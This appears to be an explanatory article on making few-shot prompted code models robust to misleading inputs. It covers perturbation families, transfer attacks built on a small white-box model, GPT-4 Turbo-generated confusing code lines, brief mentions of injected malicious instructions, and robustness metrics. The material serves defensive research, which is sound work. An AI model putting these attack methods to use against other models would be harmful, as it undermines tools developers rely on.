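# Making few-shot prompted code models more robust to adversarial inputs without retraining

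## Few-shot prompted code models and the inputs that mislead them

A code model is a language model that writes code, translates ordinary language into it, or analyses existing code. Some code models, such as StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder, were trained mainly on code. Others, such as the GPT and Claude series, are general models that also handle code well. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of both kinds, reports that their success rate on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, rose from single digits to over 95%. But HumanEval problems are cleanly worded, and a code model can still go wrong when somebody rewords the problem, misspells a word or leaves a false comment in the code, even though the right answer is the same.

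The usual remedy is to train the model further on such inputs, which requires labelled data, computing power and access to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Many people who rely on code models lack at least one of these.

### Three tasks

Semantic parsing turns a question into a formal expression that a computer can execute, usually an SQL database query. Given the question "what can you tell me about the population of missouri" and a description of the tables, the model should produce a query that retrieves the population. The question comes from GeoQuery, a dataset of 877 questions about United States geography paired with queries. *Few-Shot Semantic Parsing with Language Models Trained on Code* found that Codex, an early OpenAI code model, was better at semantic parsing than equivalent GPT-3 models, perhaps because the target expressions look like code.

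Function naming is a simple form of code summarisation in which the model reads the body of a function and supplies its name. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks*, gave the model 500 candidate names that always included the right one, because the full list of about 14,000 did not fit in the prompt. This makes the task easier than in real use, so they treat their attack results as a lower bound.

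The third task is writing a program from a description. HumanEval has 164 such problems in Python, with 7.7 tests each on average, and any program that passes the tests counts as correct.

Researchers also use output prediction as a diagnostic test. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) showed models a short program and an input and asked what the program returns. Running the program would be quicker, but the exercise tests whether a model follows the code or relies on what the names and comments suggest.

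### What goes into the prompt

Few-shot prompting means putting a few solved examples of the task, called demonstrations, before the new input. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) evaluated GPT-3 this way without changing its weights, allowing as many demonstrations as fit in the context window (the text a model can process at once), typically 10 to 100. Prompting without demonstrations is called "zero-shot". The ability to pick up a task from the prompt is called in-context learning, which the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes as a way of activating knowledge the model acquired in pre-training.

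For semantic parsing, a widely copied prompt format comes from Rajkumar, Li and Bahdanau (2022), in *Evaluating the Text-to-SQL Capabilities of Large Language Models*. Here is a miniature of it, with an invented table:

```sql
CREATE TABLE state (
  state_name text PRIMARY KEY,
  population integer,
  capital text
);
/* SELECT * FROM state LIMIT 1;
   state_name   population   capital
   texas        29145505     austin   */

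-- Using valid SQLite, answer the following questions
-- for the tables provided above.

-- what is the capital of ohio
SELECT capital FROM state WHERE state_name = 'ohio';

-- how many people live in texas
SELECT population FROM state WHERE state_name = 'texas';

-- what can you tell me about the population of missouri
```

The `CREATE TABLE` command gives the schema (the tables, their columns and the links between them), and a sample row shows what the data look like. The prompt then gives a one-sentence instruction, two demonstrations, and the new question, which the model has to continue with a query. Rajkumar and colleagues measured how some of these parts affect accuracy on Spider, a larger benchmark, before adding any demonstrations. With the question alone, 8.3% of Codex's queries returned the right result. Adding the schema raised that to 59.9%, and adding three sample rows per table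 raised it to 67.0%, but with ten rows it fell to 63.3%.

Zhuo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On Robustness of Prompt-based Semantic Parsing with Large Pre-trained Language Model*, took over this format to study how Codex copes with altered questions. They write the model's prediction as

$$y' = \underset{y \in \mathcal{Y}}{\arg\max}\; P(y \mid x, \mathcal{M}, \mathcal{T};\, \theta), \qquad \mathcal{M} = \{(x_i, y_i)\}_{i=1}^{N}$$

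Here *x* is the new question, $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of *N* demonstrations, each a question $x_i$ with its correct query $y_i$, and $\mathcal{T}$ is the schema. The model returns the output in $\mathcal{Y}$, the set of all possible outputs, to which it assigns the highest probability. In practice it builds the query piece by piece and picks the most likely next piece each time, which only approximates the maximum. The semicolon separates out the weights θ, which stay fixed from one prompt to the next. Anyone who cannot change θ can therefore change only *x*, $\mathcal{M}$, $\mathcal{T}$, the instruction, or how *y'* is handled afterwards.

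Chat models receive the same content as a series of messages. In their function-naming prompt, Zhang and colleagues use a system message to require a one-word answer and list the permitted names. Each demonstration follows as a pair of messages, with a function body from the "user" and its name from the "assistant". The new function comes last.

### What counts as an adversarial input

A perturbation is a change to an input that leaves its meaning, or a program's behaviour, the same. Zhuo and colleagues call a perturbed question adversarial if human judges find that it means what the original meant and the model nevertheless fails to produce the correct query. Hossen and Hei (2024), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models for Code*, add a condition. Write *f* for the model, and let *F* be 1 if a generated program is correct for the original problem and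 0 if it is not. They then look for an altered prompt $x_{\text{adv}}$, close to *x* in wording, such that

$$F(f(x)) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad F(f(x_{\text{adv}})) = 0$$

The added condition, on the left, requires the model to have solved the original problem. Without it, a problem the model couldn't solve even in its original form would count as a successful attack.

An input is therefore adversarial only relative to a particular model, and many perturbations are not adversarial at all. *Chain-of-Code Collapse* (2025) reworded 100 programming problems in several ways and found that Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when the problems were rewritten as stories and worse when they were moved to another domain.

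For examples on the code side, here is an invented function, to which the table below applies alterations of the kinds that Lam and colleagues use. It counts how often neighbouring characters in a string differ, so it returns 1 for the input `'0011'`:

```python
def count_changes(text):
    changes = 0
    for left, right in zip(text, text[1:]):
        if left != right:
            changes += 1
    return changes
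```

The first three rows below alter the Missouri question, the next three alter this function, and the last adds to a programming problem.

| Family | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | tell me about the population | te11 me about th e population |
| Word substitution | what can you tell me about the population | what will you tell me about a population |
| Paraphrase | the whole Missouri question | What information can you provide on Missouri's population? |
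| Renamed variables | `count_changes(text)` | `f(Var_1)` |
| Dead code | no extra lines | `while False: TempVar1 = text` |
| Misleading comment | `return changes` | `return changes # The return value is 3` |
| Misleading trailing code | problem statement alone | statement, then `left, right = 0, len(nums) - 1` |

All three altered questions changed Codex's output, but at least one of them, "What will you tell me about a population of missouri", is hardly the same question as the original. It got into the test set even though human experts picked the best of ten candidates for each perturbation. Some of the errors a study counts against the model may therefore come from faults in the test.

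Perturbations of code are safer in this respect, because researchers can run the program before and after the change. Renaming removes hints that the model may have relied on, so in Lam and colleagues' tests it hurt performance far more on programs whose functions originally had descriptive names. Dead code, such as a loop under the condition `False`, never executes. Zhang and colleagues also insert print statements, which do execute but don't change the function's result. Comments have no effect on execution, even when they are wrong. *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation* (2025) gives the example of a comment that describes a brute-force recursive function as using dynamic programming (storing partial results for reuse).

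Trailing code is the least clear test of robustness among these families, because a human programmer could reasonably read the added lines as a starting point that the client wants kept. Hossen and Hei append one to three lines of code to a problem statement, such as the two-pointer line in the table, and still grade the answer by the original tests.

These families are still in use after several generations of models. The evaluation framework *TREAT* (2025) uses the perturbations of Lam and colleagues, and *Beyond True or False* (2026) includes renaming and dead code among the 26 transformations it uses to test whether models reason soundly about security flaws.

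### Attacks, noise and inserted instructions

Misleading input can arise by accident, and Hossen and Hei explicitly include such cases. Real codebases contain vague variable names and comments that are years out of date, and people type questions in a hurry.

Unlike noise, a deliberate attacker searches for inputs that make the model fail. Zhang and colleagues reuse an attack that Srikant and colleagues published in 2021. It treats a program as a sequence of *n* places where a harmless edit is possible and allows at most *k* edits. An optimization procedure picks the places and the inserted words that most increase the error of a small model whose weights the attacker can read. The attacker then tries the result on a large model, which makes it a transfer attack. An attacker might want to get a malicious program past an automatic classifier, or to pass off open-source code as their own. How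 often the model fails on typical inputs is what matters against noise, but a rare failure can be enough for an attacker, who will look for it and may know which defense is in place.

Inserted instructions are a different problem from perturbed inputs. *MaPPing Your Model* (2024) places malicious instructions before an otherwise normal programming task to make the model write code that does something extra. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) includes 4,000 prompts in which the user explicitly tells the model to install a software package that does not exist. In both cases, the model errs by following a competing instruction in the prompt. A perturbed input contains no such instruction, and the model fails at the task the user set, so a defense against one problem may not work against the other.

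The distinction is not perfectly sharp. One of the handwritten additions that Hossen and Hei use is a comment containing a request for checks involving pi and the golden ratio, which any ordinary reader would take as an instruction.

### Why not simply retrain?

Adversarial training perturbs the inputs in ordinary training pairs, keeps their correct outputs, and adds the new pairs to the training set. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error, then pushes the model to rely on features of the input that survive perturbation. Zhuo and colleagues note that this works for smaller semantic parsers, though it sometimes lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

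For large models they see two obstacles. The first is computation, as they put the version of Codex they tested at 175 billion parameters. The second is annotation, because somebody who knows both SQL and the database has to write the correct query for each training question. Zhang and colleagues add that the owners of commercial models do not release the weights. Some vendors will nevertheless fine-tune a closed model on a customer's data, and Rajkumar and colleagues report preliminary results from fine-tuning GPT-3 models on Spider. But the customer still needs the data and can use only the training procedure the vendor offers.

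Zhuo and colleagues give two reasons why putting the perturbed examples in the prompt cannot simply replace training on them.

One limit of few-shot prompting is the space in the prompt. Rajkumar and colleagues could fit 40 GeoQuery demonstrations into the larger Codex model's prompt, but only 10 from Scholar, a dataset on academic publications with longer queries and a more complicated schema. A training set can hold thousands of perturbed examples. Context windows have grown greatly since 2022, so this limit matters much less now, although a longer prompt still costs more on every call.

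The other reason is that in-context learning takes no gradient step. The demonstrations leave θ unchanged, and nothing has optimised the model to resist perturbation. This argument is weaker than it looks. In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) argue that the attention mechanism, by which a model draws on earlier parts of its prompt, has a mathematical form dual to gradient descent, so that demonstrations act as implicit fine-tuning. If they are right, the prompt does produce something like an update, which lasts only as long as the demonstrations are in the prompt.

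Prompting with demonstrations can also work better than fine-tuning when data are scarce. Rajkumar and colleagues found that Codex, with up to 40 GeoQuery examples in its prompt, far outperformed T5-3B, a smaller model fine-tuned on the same examples. Part of that lead did not come from the demonstrations, since Codex was already ahead on GeoQuery without any. The comparison also measured accuracy on ordinary questions, so experiments with perturbed inputs are needed to determine whether demonstrations in a prompt can make a model more robust.

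### What a defender can change

The least intrusive options leave the user's input unchanged and alter the rest of the prompt. A defender can show more demonstrations, choose them more carefully, or include perturbed ones. The defender can also add a sentence that warns the model about misleading content, or one that allows it to answer "I don't know". Some of these options require knowledge of the attack. For example, Zhang and colleagues assume that the defender knows which kinds of perturbation to expect and has a few perturbed samples with their correct names.

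The defender can also edit the input before the model answers. Some edits need no model. Lam and colleagues prepare their clean programs by parsing them and printing them out again, which deletes every comment. The same method would remove misleading comments, along with the true ones. It would not remove a misleading print statement, which is ordinary code. The defender needs program analysis or another call to a language model to remove that.

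A developer can also check the output without changing the input, by asking for several answers and taking a vote, running tests on the generated program, or looking up whether a package it names exists. The methods described so far are training-free because they change only the prompt, the input or the handling of outputs. Low-data methods adjust the model itself, or a small component added to it, using few examples and little computing power. Full adversarial training requires the most retraining.

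The methods are ordered by how deeply they intervene in the system, and ordering them by compute can give a different result. A vote over ten answers requires generating ten answers on every call, while a small change to the weights uses most of its compute upfront.

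## Building a test set and measuring robustness

Testing a defense requires knowing how often the model fails without it. Three studies measured both the undefended failure rate and the effect of a defense: Zhuo and colleagues on database queries, Zhang and colleagues on function names, and Hossen and Hei on written programs. They obtained their misleading inputs and scored the answers in different ways, so a 25% loss in one study isn't equivalent to a 25% loss in another.

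### Where the misleading inputs come from

Zhuo and colleagues altered each of the 182 test questions in GeoQuery and the 315 in Scholar in seven ways. Five of the alterations are small: misspelling two words, deleting two, swapping two, replacing two with synonyms, and inserting two new ones. The sixth rewrites the whole question with QuillBot, a commercial paraphrasing tool. The seventh adds a meaningless ending to the unchanged question ("who is who; what is what; when is when" and so on).

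Random edits can easily ruin a question, so Zhuo and colleagues filtered them. For each question and each kind of alteration, they generated 20 candidates and kept the ten closest to the original according to Sentence-BERT, a model that turns sentences into vectors so that similar sentences end up near each other. Human experts then chose the best of the ten. This procedure does not favour candidates that Codex gets wrong, whereas an attacker would try all 20 and keep whichever made the model fail. The test set is therefore closer to ordinary noise than to a deliberate attack.

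Zhang and colleagues searched for damaging inputs on a different model from the ones they tested. Their attack reads the weights of a small model with 48 million parameters and may edit at most five places in a function. They took 1,000 Python functions that the small model had named correctly, altered them, and tested five much larger models on the results. The small model names only about 25% of the full dataset correctly, so the sample contains only functions that were easy for it.

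The code in this test set has no indentation, and names such as `application_name` are split into separate words, because the small model takes code in that form. Programmers would not paste code like that into a chat window, and it is hard to say how much the format affected the large models.

Hossen and Hei had another language model, GPT-4 Turbo, write the misleading lines. They gave it a programming problem and asked it to add one to three lines of valid Python that would confuse a coding assistant, such as unused variables, pointless conditions or comments that suggest a wrong approach. They call this method DegradePrompter. The problems came from HumanEval and MBPP, a set of 427 short Python problems with about three tests each. For comparison, they tried lines picked at random from a short handwritten list.

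To check that the altered problem stayed close to the original, they converted both into vectors and measured the cosine distance between them, which is 0 when two vectors point in the same direction. The average distance was about 0.04, well under their limits of 0.1 for HumanEval and 0.2 for MBPP. This is weak evidence that the meaning survived, because a short addition to a long problem statement may barely move the vector even if a reader would take it as a new requirement.

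No one in the three studies tuned the inputs against the large model itself. An attacker who could query that model repeatedly would probably do better.

### Scoring the answers

All three studies grade answers automatically. Zhuo and colleagues run the model's query and compare what it returns with what the reference query returns, because two correct queries can look quite different. Zhang and colleagues check the name the model picked, and Hossen and Hei run unit tests. The studies then summarise the grades in different ways, which are easiest to compare on one invented set of results. Suppose a model answers 100 questions before and after perturbation:

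| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| **Wrong before** | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Standard accuracy, on the unperturbed questions, is 60%. Perturbation accuracy, on the perturbed versions of all the questions, is 50%. The other two scores ignore the 40 questions that the model got wrong to begin with:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{45}{60} = 75\%, \qquad \text{attack success rate (ASR)} = \frac{15}{60} = 25\%$$

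So the same answers give a 10-point fall in accuracy and an ASR of 25%. The ASR is higher partly because its denominator is smaller and partly because it excludes the five questions that the model got right only after perturbation, which offset some of the losses in overall accuracy.

Robust accuracy and ASR add up to 100% when the model has to answer every question. Zhang and colleagues count only wrong answers as successful attacks, so in their experiments with an "I don't know" option, a model that always declined would have an ASR of zero. An ASR from such an experiment is hard to interpret without the share of questions the model declined.

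The ASR denominators also differ between models. GPT-4 named 670 of the 1,000 functions correctly before the attack and CodeLlama only 90, so their ASRs are measured on different sets of functions.

For program writing, Hossen and Hei use pass@1. They generated ten programs per problem at a temperature of 0.4 (temperature sets how much chance enters into the choice of each next piece of text). If seven of the ten pass all the tests, the problem scores 0.7, and pass@1 is the average over all problems. Write *C* for pass@1 on the clean problems, *A* for pass@1 under attack, and *D* for pass@1 under attack with a defense in place. Their two summary scores are the correctness degradation rate under attack (CDRA) and the attack neutralization rate (ANR):

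$$\text{CDRA} = \frac{C - A}{C}, \qquad \text{ANR} = \frac{C' - A}{C - A} \;\text{ with }\; C' = D$$

The CDRA is the share of the original score that the attack removes, and the ANR is the share of that loss that the defense recovers. For GPT-4o on MBPP, *C* is 87.0, *A* is 74.9, and *D* is 81.5 with a warning added to the prompt:

$$\text{CDRA} = \frac{87.0 - 74.9}{87.0} = 13.9\%, \qquad \text{ANR} = \frac{81.5 - 74.9}{87.0 - 74.9} = 54.5\%$$

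The CDRA is a net figure, so in the invented example it would be (60 − 50)/60, or 16.7%, while the ASR is 25%. A model reported at 17% in one paper may therefore be as robust as a model reported at 25% in another.

A worse problem is that the ANR is unreliable when the attack does little damage. On HumanEval, GPT-4o scored 92.7 clean, 90.2 under attack and 91.8 with the defense, for an ANR of 1.6/2.5, or 64%. That looks better than the 54.5% on MBPP, even though the defense recovered 6.6 points on MBPP and only 1.6 on HumanEval. HumanEval is so small that the 2.5-point loss is equivalent to about four problems. If the defended score had been one point lower, the ANR would have been 24%.

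The ANR can also exceed 100%. *C* is measured without the defense, so if the extra instruction makes the model better at programming in general, the ANR rises as though the model had become more resistant to the attack. The three pass@1 values are more informative than the ratio, and anyone testing a defense should also measure pass@1 on the clean problems with the defense on.

### How much the models of 2022 to 2024 lost

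Zhuo and colleagues tested the mid-2022 version of code-davinci-002, the strongest Codex model. These are its scores with no demonstrations in the prompt:

| Alteration | GeoQuery accuracy (%) | Scholar accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.14 | 12.21 |
| Typos | 53.85 | 11.35 |
| Deleted words | 50.55 | 10.52 |
| Synonyms | 42.31 | 8.40 |
| Inserted words | 38.46 | 8.31 |
| Swapped words | 37.36 | 8.31 |
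| Meaningless ending | 35.71 | 7.88 |
| Paraphrase | 31.87 | 5.22 |

On GeoQuery, Codex answered 104 of the 182 original questions correctly. It answered 98 correctly when typos were added, a difference too small to support much of a conclusion, but only 58 when the questions were paraphrased. At most 58 of the original 104 correct answers can therefore have stayed correct after paraphrasing, so robust accuracy for that alteration was no higher than 56%.

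The small effect of typos surprised Zhuo and colleagues, because earlier work had found typos to be the most effective attack on BERT, an older language model. They say deletion had little effect because it mostly removes words such as "the" and "a". They suggest that paraphrasing has an effect because the rewriting tool introduces more complex language. Paraphrasing may also make some questions vaguer. "What information can you provide on Missouri's population?" could reasonably call for more than one number, but a query that returned more than one would count as wrong.

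Codex's accuracy on Scholar fell by at most seven points, but it was already low, and paraphrasing cut the number of correct answers by more than half. The Scholar percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 315, so they may be averages over several runs.

Zhang and colleagues did put demonstrations in the prompt, all of them unperturbed, so theirs is the only one of the three baselines that describes few-shot prompting as people normally use it. They tested models from 2023:

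| Model | Clean functions named correctly (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Small model the attack was built on | 100 | 44.76 |
| GPT-4 | 67.0 | 21.04 |
| Claude 2 | 59.6 | 22.99 |
| Claude Instant 1 | 47.4 | 25.11 |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.7 | 29.49 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 9.0 | 53.33 |

The small model's 100% is by construction, since the test contains only functions it had named correctly. The attack turned 141 of GPT-4's 670 correct names into wrong ones, so it worked about half as often on GPT-4 as on the model it was built on. That is still a lot for an attacker who never queried GPT-4. The CodeLlama row is weak evidence because that model tended to write long explanations when prompted for one word, and Zhang and colleagues advise caution about it.

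Some of the 141 failures may have nothing to do with the attack. Zhang and colleagues saw answers vary from run to run even with the temperature set to 0, so a model might have changed its answer if they had sent the same clean function twice. A test of this kind should include a second run on the clean set to measure how many correct answers turn wrong by chance.

Hossen and Hei tested models from 2023 and 2024. The table gives a selection of their pass@1 scores, before and after GPT-4 Turbo's additions:

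| Model | HumanEval | CDRA (%) | MBPP | CDRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7 → 90.2 | 2.7 | 87.0 → 74.9 | 13.9 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 82.3 → 62.6 | 23.9 | 78.7 → 61.7 | 21.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 74.8 → 56.2 | 24.9 | 79.2 → 64.7 | 18.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 75.7 → 66.1 | 12.7 | 78.3 → 67.8 | 13.4 |
| WizardCoder 15B | 55.3 → 36.3 | 34.4 | 61.6 → 46.4 | 24.7 |

They conclude that commercial models are more resilient than open ones, but their results support this only loosely. DeepSeek-Coder, an open model, lost a smaller share of its performance than Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash on both benchmarks, and much of the commercial models' advantage on HumanEval comes from GPT-4o.

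The handwritten lines did far less damage to the stronger models. GPT-4o lost 1.3% of its HumanEval score, and Claude 3 Sonnet scored very slightly higher with the lines than without them. But OctoCoder, an open model with 15 billion parameters, lost 53.2%, compared with 32.1% for the lines GPT-4 Turbo wrote. Almost any stray line of code can apparently cause a weak model to fail, so an elaborate attack isn't always the harder test.

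### Counting only the worst case

The tests so far use one altered version of each kind per input. But a user may phrase the same request in many ways and want the model to handle all of them. ReCode, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues published in 2022, scores models by this stricter standard. It alters Python problems in about 30 ways, which cover the docstring (the description of what the function should do), the function's name, the syntax of any existing code, and the formatting.

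Rabbi, Ding and Yang (2025), in *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation*, extended it to Java, C++ and JavaScript. For each problem and each kind of alteration, they make *s* = 5 altered prompts and generate one program from each. A problem counts as solved only if all five programs pass. With *N* problems, of which $RC_s$ meet this condition, the scores are

$$RP_s@1 = \frac{RC_s}{N}, \qquad RD_s@1 = \frac{\text{pass@1} - RP_s@1}{\text{pass@1}}$$

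where pass@1 is the score on the original prompts. $RP$ stands for "robust pass" and $RD$ for "robust drop". A further score, "robust relative", counts the problems whose result changed in either direction and divides by *N*. In the invented example of 100 questions, with one altered version of each, that would be (15 + 5)/100, or 20%.

Requiring a model to pass all five altered versions of a prompt makes it look much less robust than requiring three. With altered docstrings in Java, Magicoder 7B, an open code model, fell from 63% on the original prompts to 42%, a relative drop of 33%. When Rabbi and colleagues required only three passes out of five, the same model scored 56%, a drop of 11%. The same change reduced Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's drop from 52% to 14%. The three-out-of-five score better reflects how a model does on a typical request. The five-out-of-five score suits a developer who expects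 a hostile user to keep rephrasing until the model fails, although five random alterations are still a much weaker test than a search for alterations that cause failures.

Worst-case scores can also make a model look fragile when it is merely inconsistent. Imagine a model that solves every problem with a probability of 0.9 on each attempt. It scores 90% with one attempt per problem. If it has to succeed five times in a row, it scores

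$$0.9^5 \approx 59\%$$

which is a robust drop of 34%, even if all five prompts are identical. Rabbi and colleagues describe their scoring as greedy, which would mean that the model always takes the most likely next piece of text and chance plays no part. But they also report a temperature of 0.2, and they note that identical prompts can yield different programs. Some of the measured drop may therefore be chance. The fair comparison would be five attempts at the original prompt.

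The alterations were mostly mild. In one example, CodeGen 6B wrote a correct JavaScript function for `greatestCommonDivisor` but an incorrect one when a typo changed the name to `grewtestCommonDivisor`. Two people rated 300 pairs of original and altered prompts for similarity in meaning, and the average was about 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their agreement beyond chance was low, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.06 and 0.26 (1 is perfect agreement). That can happen when nearly all the ratings are high, so it doesn't necessarily mean the prompts were bad.

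Rabbi and colleagues also used much stricter unit tests than the original HumanEval, with over 700 per problem on average. More programs failed, but the relative drop under perturbation stayed roughly the same. The small test suites in older studies therefore probably inflated scores both before and after the attack, without changing the comparison much.

### Newer models, reasoning and scale

All the models above are now old. The most useful comparison of newer ones comes from *TREAT*, which includes 16 undefended models in its robustness test. The models predict the output of programs from two coding-practice websites, and the perturbations come from CodeCrash, the benchmark by Lam and colleagues. One version of each program combines renamed variables, rewritten conditions and junk code. The others contain misleading comments, misleading print statements, or a plausible but false hint about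 the answer.

The table shows a selection of the results. The last two columns give the change from each model's clean score, first for misleading comments and then averaged over all four versions.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Comments (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **After reasoning** | | | |
| GPT-5 | 99.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.1 | −2.5 | −2.8 |
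| Qwen3-32B | 98.6 | −4.9 | −4.0 |
| o4-mini | 99.0 | −13.6 | −5.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94.7 | −2.5 | −6.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.6 | −27.6 | −12.3 |
| **Answering directly** | | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85.6 | −7.9 | −6.7 |
| GPT-4o | 73.1 | −21.1 | −20.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.8 | −30.5 | −22.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.6 | −31.1 | −28.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 63.5 | −25.0 | −30.9 |

Over all 16 models the average loss was 14.1%. That number describes hardly any of them, because there are really two groups. The seven models that reasoned before answering lost 4.6% on average, and the nine that answered directly lost 21.5%. (The text of *TREAT* puts the average loss from misleading comments at 20.0%, but its own results average to 16.0%.)

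Reasoning seems to help a lot, though most of these comparisons are between different models. The closest to a controlled comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek trained from the same base model. V3, which answered directly, lost 28.3%, while R1, which reasoned first, lost 2.8%. It makes sense that reasoning would help on this task in particular, because a model that works through the program line by line depends less on the comments. Output prediction can't show whether reasoning also protects models when they write programs or database queries.

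The protection from reasoning is also uneven. Qwen3-235B still lost 27.6% to misleading comments with reasoning, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet without it held up about as well overall as Claude Sonnet 4 with it. The reasoning models also got between 95% and 100% of the clean programs right, so the programs were easy for them. GPT-5 lost nothing, which shows that it can disregard a false comment in a short program, but it might do worse on a program that it finds hard to follow even without a false comment.

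Reasoning also takes more computation. On 1,279 questions of this kind, Lam and colleagues found that self-checking made reasoning models produce two to three times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model generates and vendors charge for). In one case, QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, wrote over 12,000 redundant tokens when given false hints.

A larger model is a less dependable remedy. In the table, Qwen3-235B lost three times as much as Qwen3-32B. Misleading comments account for about two-thirds of the gap, but the larger model also lost more to misleading print statements and false hints. This is weaker evidence against size than it looks, because the larger model uses only about 22 billion of its parameters for any one token. Older results are just as mixed. In Hossen and Hei's HumanEval test, the CDRA of CodeLlama fell from 25% at 7 billion parameters to 18% at 13 billion and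 13% at 34 billion. On MBPP it was about 25% at all three sizes. Rabbi and colleagues found that with altered docstrings, CodeGen's robust drop worsened from 56% to 66% in Java but improved from 57% to 50% in C++ when the model grew from 2 to 6 billion parameters. Those models solved only around 20 of the 164 problems before the docstrings were altered, so a change in a few problems could reverse the result.

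None of these figures covers a model released in 2026. Anyone using a newer model should evaluate it on a perturbed test set before adding any defense. If the model behaves like GPT-5 did in *TREAT*, there may be almost no lost accuracy to recover, and the defense could only cost money or lower accuracy on clean inputs.

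## Choosing how many ordinary examples to show, and which

The number of demonstrations is the simplest thing a defender can change. Zhuo and colleagues prompted Codex with randomly chosen, unperturbed training questions and their correct queries. They used up to 50 for GeoQuery and up to 10 for Scholar, whose schema takes up more of the prompt. The test queries in both datasets follow templates absent from the training data, so Codex couldn't succeed by copying a demonstration and replacing a name, such as a state.

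### More demonstrations for Codex

These are the GeoQuery results, in percent. Perturbation accuracy is the average over the seven kinds of alteration. The gap and the last column are calculated from the published scores.

| Demonstrations | Standard accuracy | Perturbation accuracy | Gap (points) | Reported robust accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.14 | 41.44 | 15.7 | – | 72.5 |
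| 5 | 66.48 | 53.38 | 13.1 | 75.67 | 80.3 |
| 10 | 74.37 | 56.80 | 17.6 | 77.28 | 76.4 |
| 20 | 79.67 | 60.43 | 19.2 | 78.74 | 75.9 |
| 30 | 81.87 | 62.61 | 19.3 | 80.44 | 76.5 |
| 40 | 83.52 | 64.42 | 19.1 | 82.07 | 77.1 |
| 50 | 84.62 | 66.58 | 18.0 | 83.22 | 78.7 |

Going from 5 to 50 demonstrations raised perturbation accuracy by 13 points, a large gain if the goal is only to answer altered questions correctly. But standard accuracy rose by 18 points, so the gap between the two widened from 13.1 to 18.0 points. Reported robust accuracy also rose, from 75.67% to 83.22%.

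The gap can widen even as robust accuracy rises. In the earlier invented example, a model got 60 of 100 questions right, with a gap of 10 points and a robust accuracy of 75%. Suppose that with more demonstrations it gets 85 right, and that perturbation makes 17 of those answers wrong and 1 wrong answer right. Robust accuracy is now 68/85, or 80%, but the gap is 16 points, because the model has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones that could turn right by luck.

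The actual figures have a problem, though. Write *S* for standard accuracy, *P* for perturbation accuracy, *R* for robust accuracy, and *G* for the share of all questions that the model gets right only after perturbation. Then

$$P = S \cdot R + G, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P \ge S \cdot R \quad \text{and} \quad R \le \frac{P}{S}$$

With 50 demonstrations, *S* · *R* is 0.8462 × 0.8322, or 70.4%, but the reported *P* is 66.58%. Every row from 10 demonstrations onward has the same kind of mismatch. Either at least one of the three numbers is wrong, or Zhuo and colleagues calculated robust accuracy differently from how they define it. Averaging over the seven kinds of alteration doesn't explain the mismatch, because *S* is the same for all seven.

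If the standard and perturbation accuracies are right, the last column gives the upper limit on robust accuracy. Robust accuracy was then 75.7% with five demonstrations, compared with at most 72.5% with none and at most 78.7% with fifty. So the first five demonstrations added at least three percentage points, and the next 45 added at most three. The extra demonstrations mostly made Codex better at GeoQuery in general, including on the altered questions.

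The benefit also depended on the type of alteration. With 50 demonstrations, Codex correctly answered 82.4% of the questions with typos, only about two points below its standard accuracy. It correctly answered 57.3% of the paraphrased questions, up from 31.9% with no demonstrations, but the gap below standard accuracy grew slightly, from 25.3 to 27.4 points.

On Scholar, Codex started from a much lower level:

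| Demonstrations | Standard accuracy (%) | Perturbation accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.29 | 7.71 | 51.12 |
| 5 | 23.08 | 16.27 | 53.10 |
| 10 | 40.32 | 25.35 | 55.97 |

These figures pass the arithmetic check. Without demonstrations, Codex scored 12.21% on the original questions and averaged 8.6% on the altered ones, and three demonstrations made almost no difference. Ten raised both accuracies a lot, but altering the questions still made 44% of the correct answers wrong. Accuracy was rising steeply when the prompt ran out of room. A current model could take many more Scholar demonstrations, so they would be worth trying.

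### Rules for choosing the demonstrations

Zhuo and colleagues then fixed the number of examples at 50 for GeoQuery and 10 for Scholar, and compared seven ways of choosing them. Each method produces one set, which goes into the prompt for every test question.

Random choice is the baseline. The low-confidence rule runs Codex on every question in the training pool without demonstrations, records its confidence in each query it writes, and picks the questions with the lowest confidence. This comes from active learning, where people label the examples that are hardest for a model.

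Two more rules use perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model (here GPT-2, a small older one). For a question of *T* tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$, it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})\right)$$

One rule takes the questions with the highest perplexity and the other takes those with the lowest, which are the most predictable ones.

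To choose *N* demonstrations, the remaining three rules use K-means clustering to divide the pool into *N* groups of similar questions, then take the question nearest the centre of each group. They differ in how they measure similarity. The first counts the single-character edits needed to turn one question into another. The second compares Sentence-BERT vectors, which reflect meaning. The third uses TF-IDF, which gives more weight to words that occur in fewer questions.

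Here is a small invented pool of six questions, from which TF-IDF clustering should choose two:

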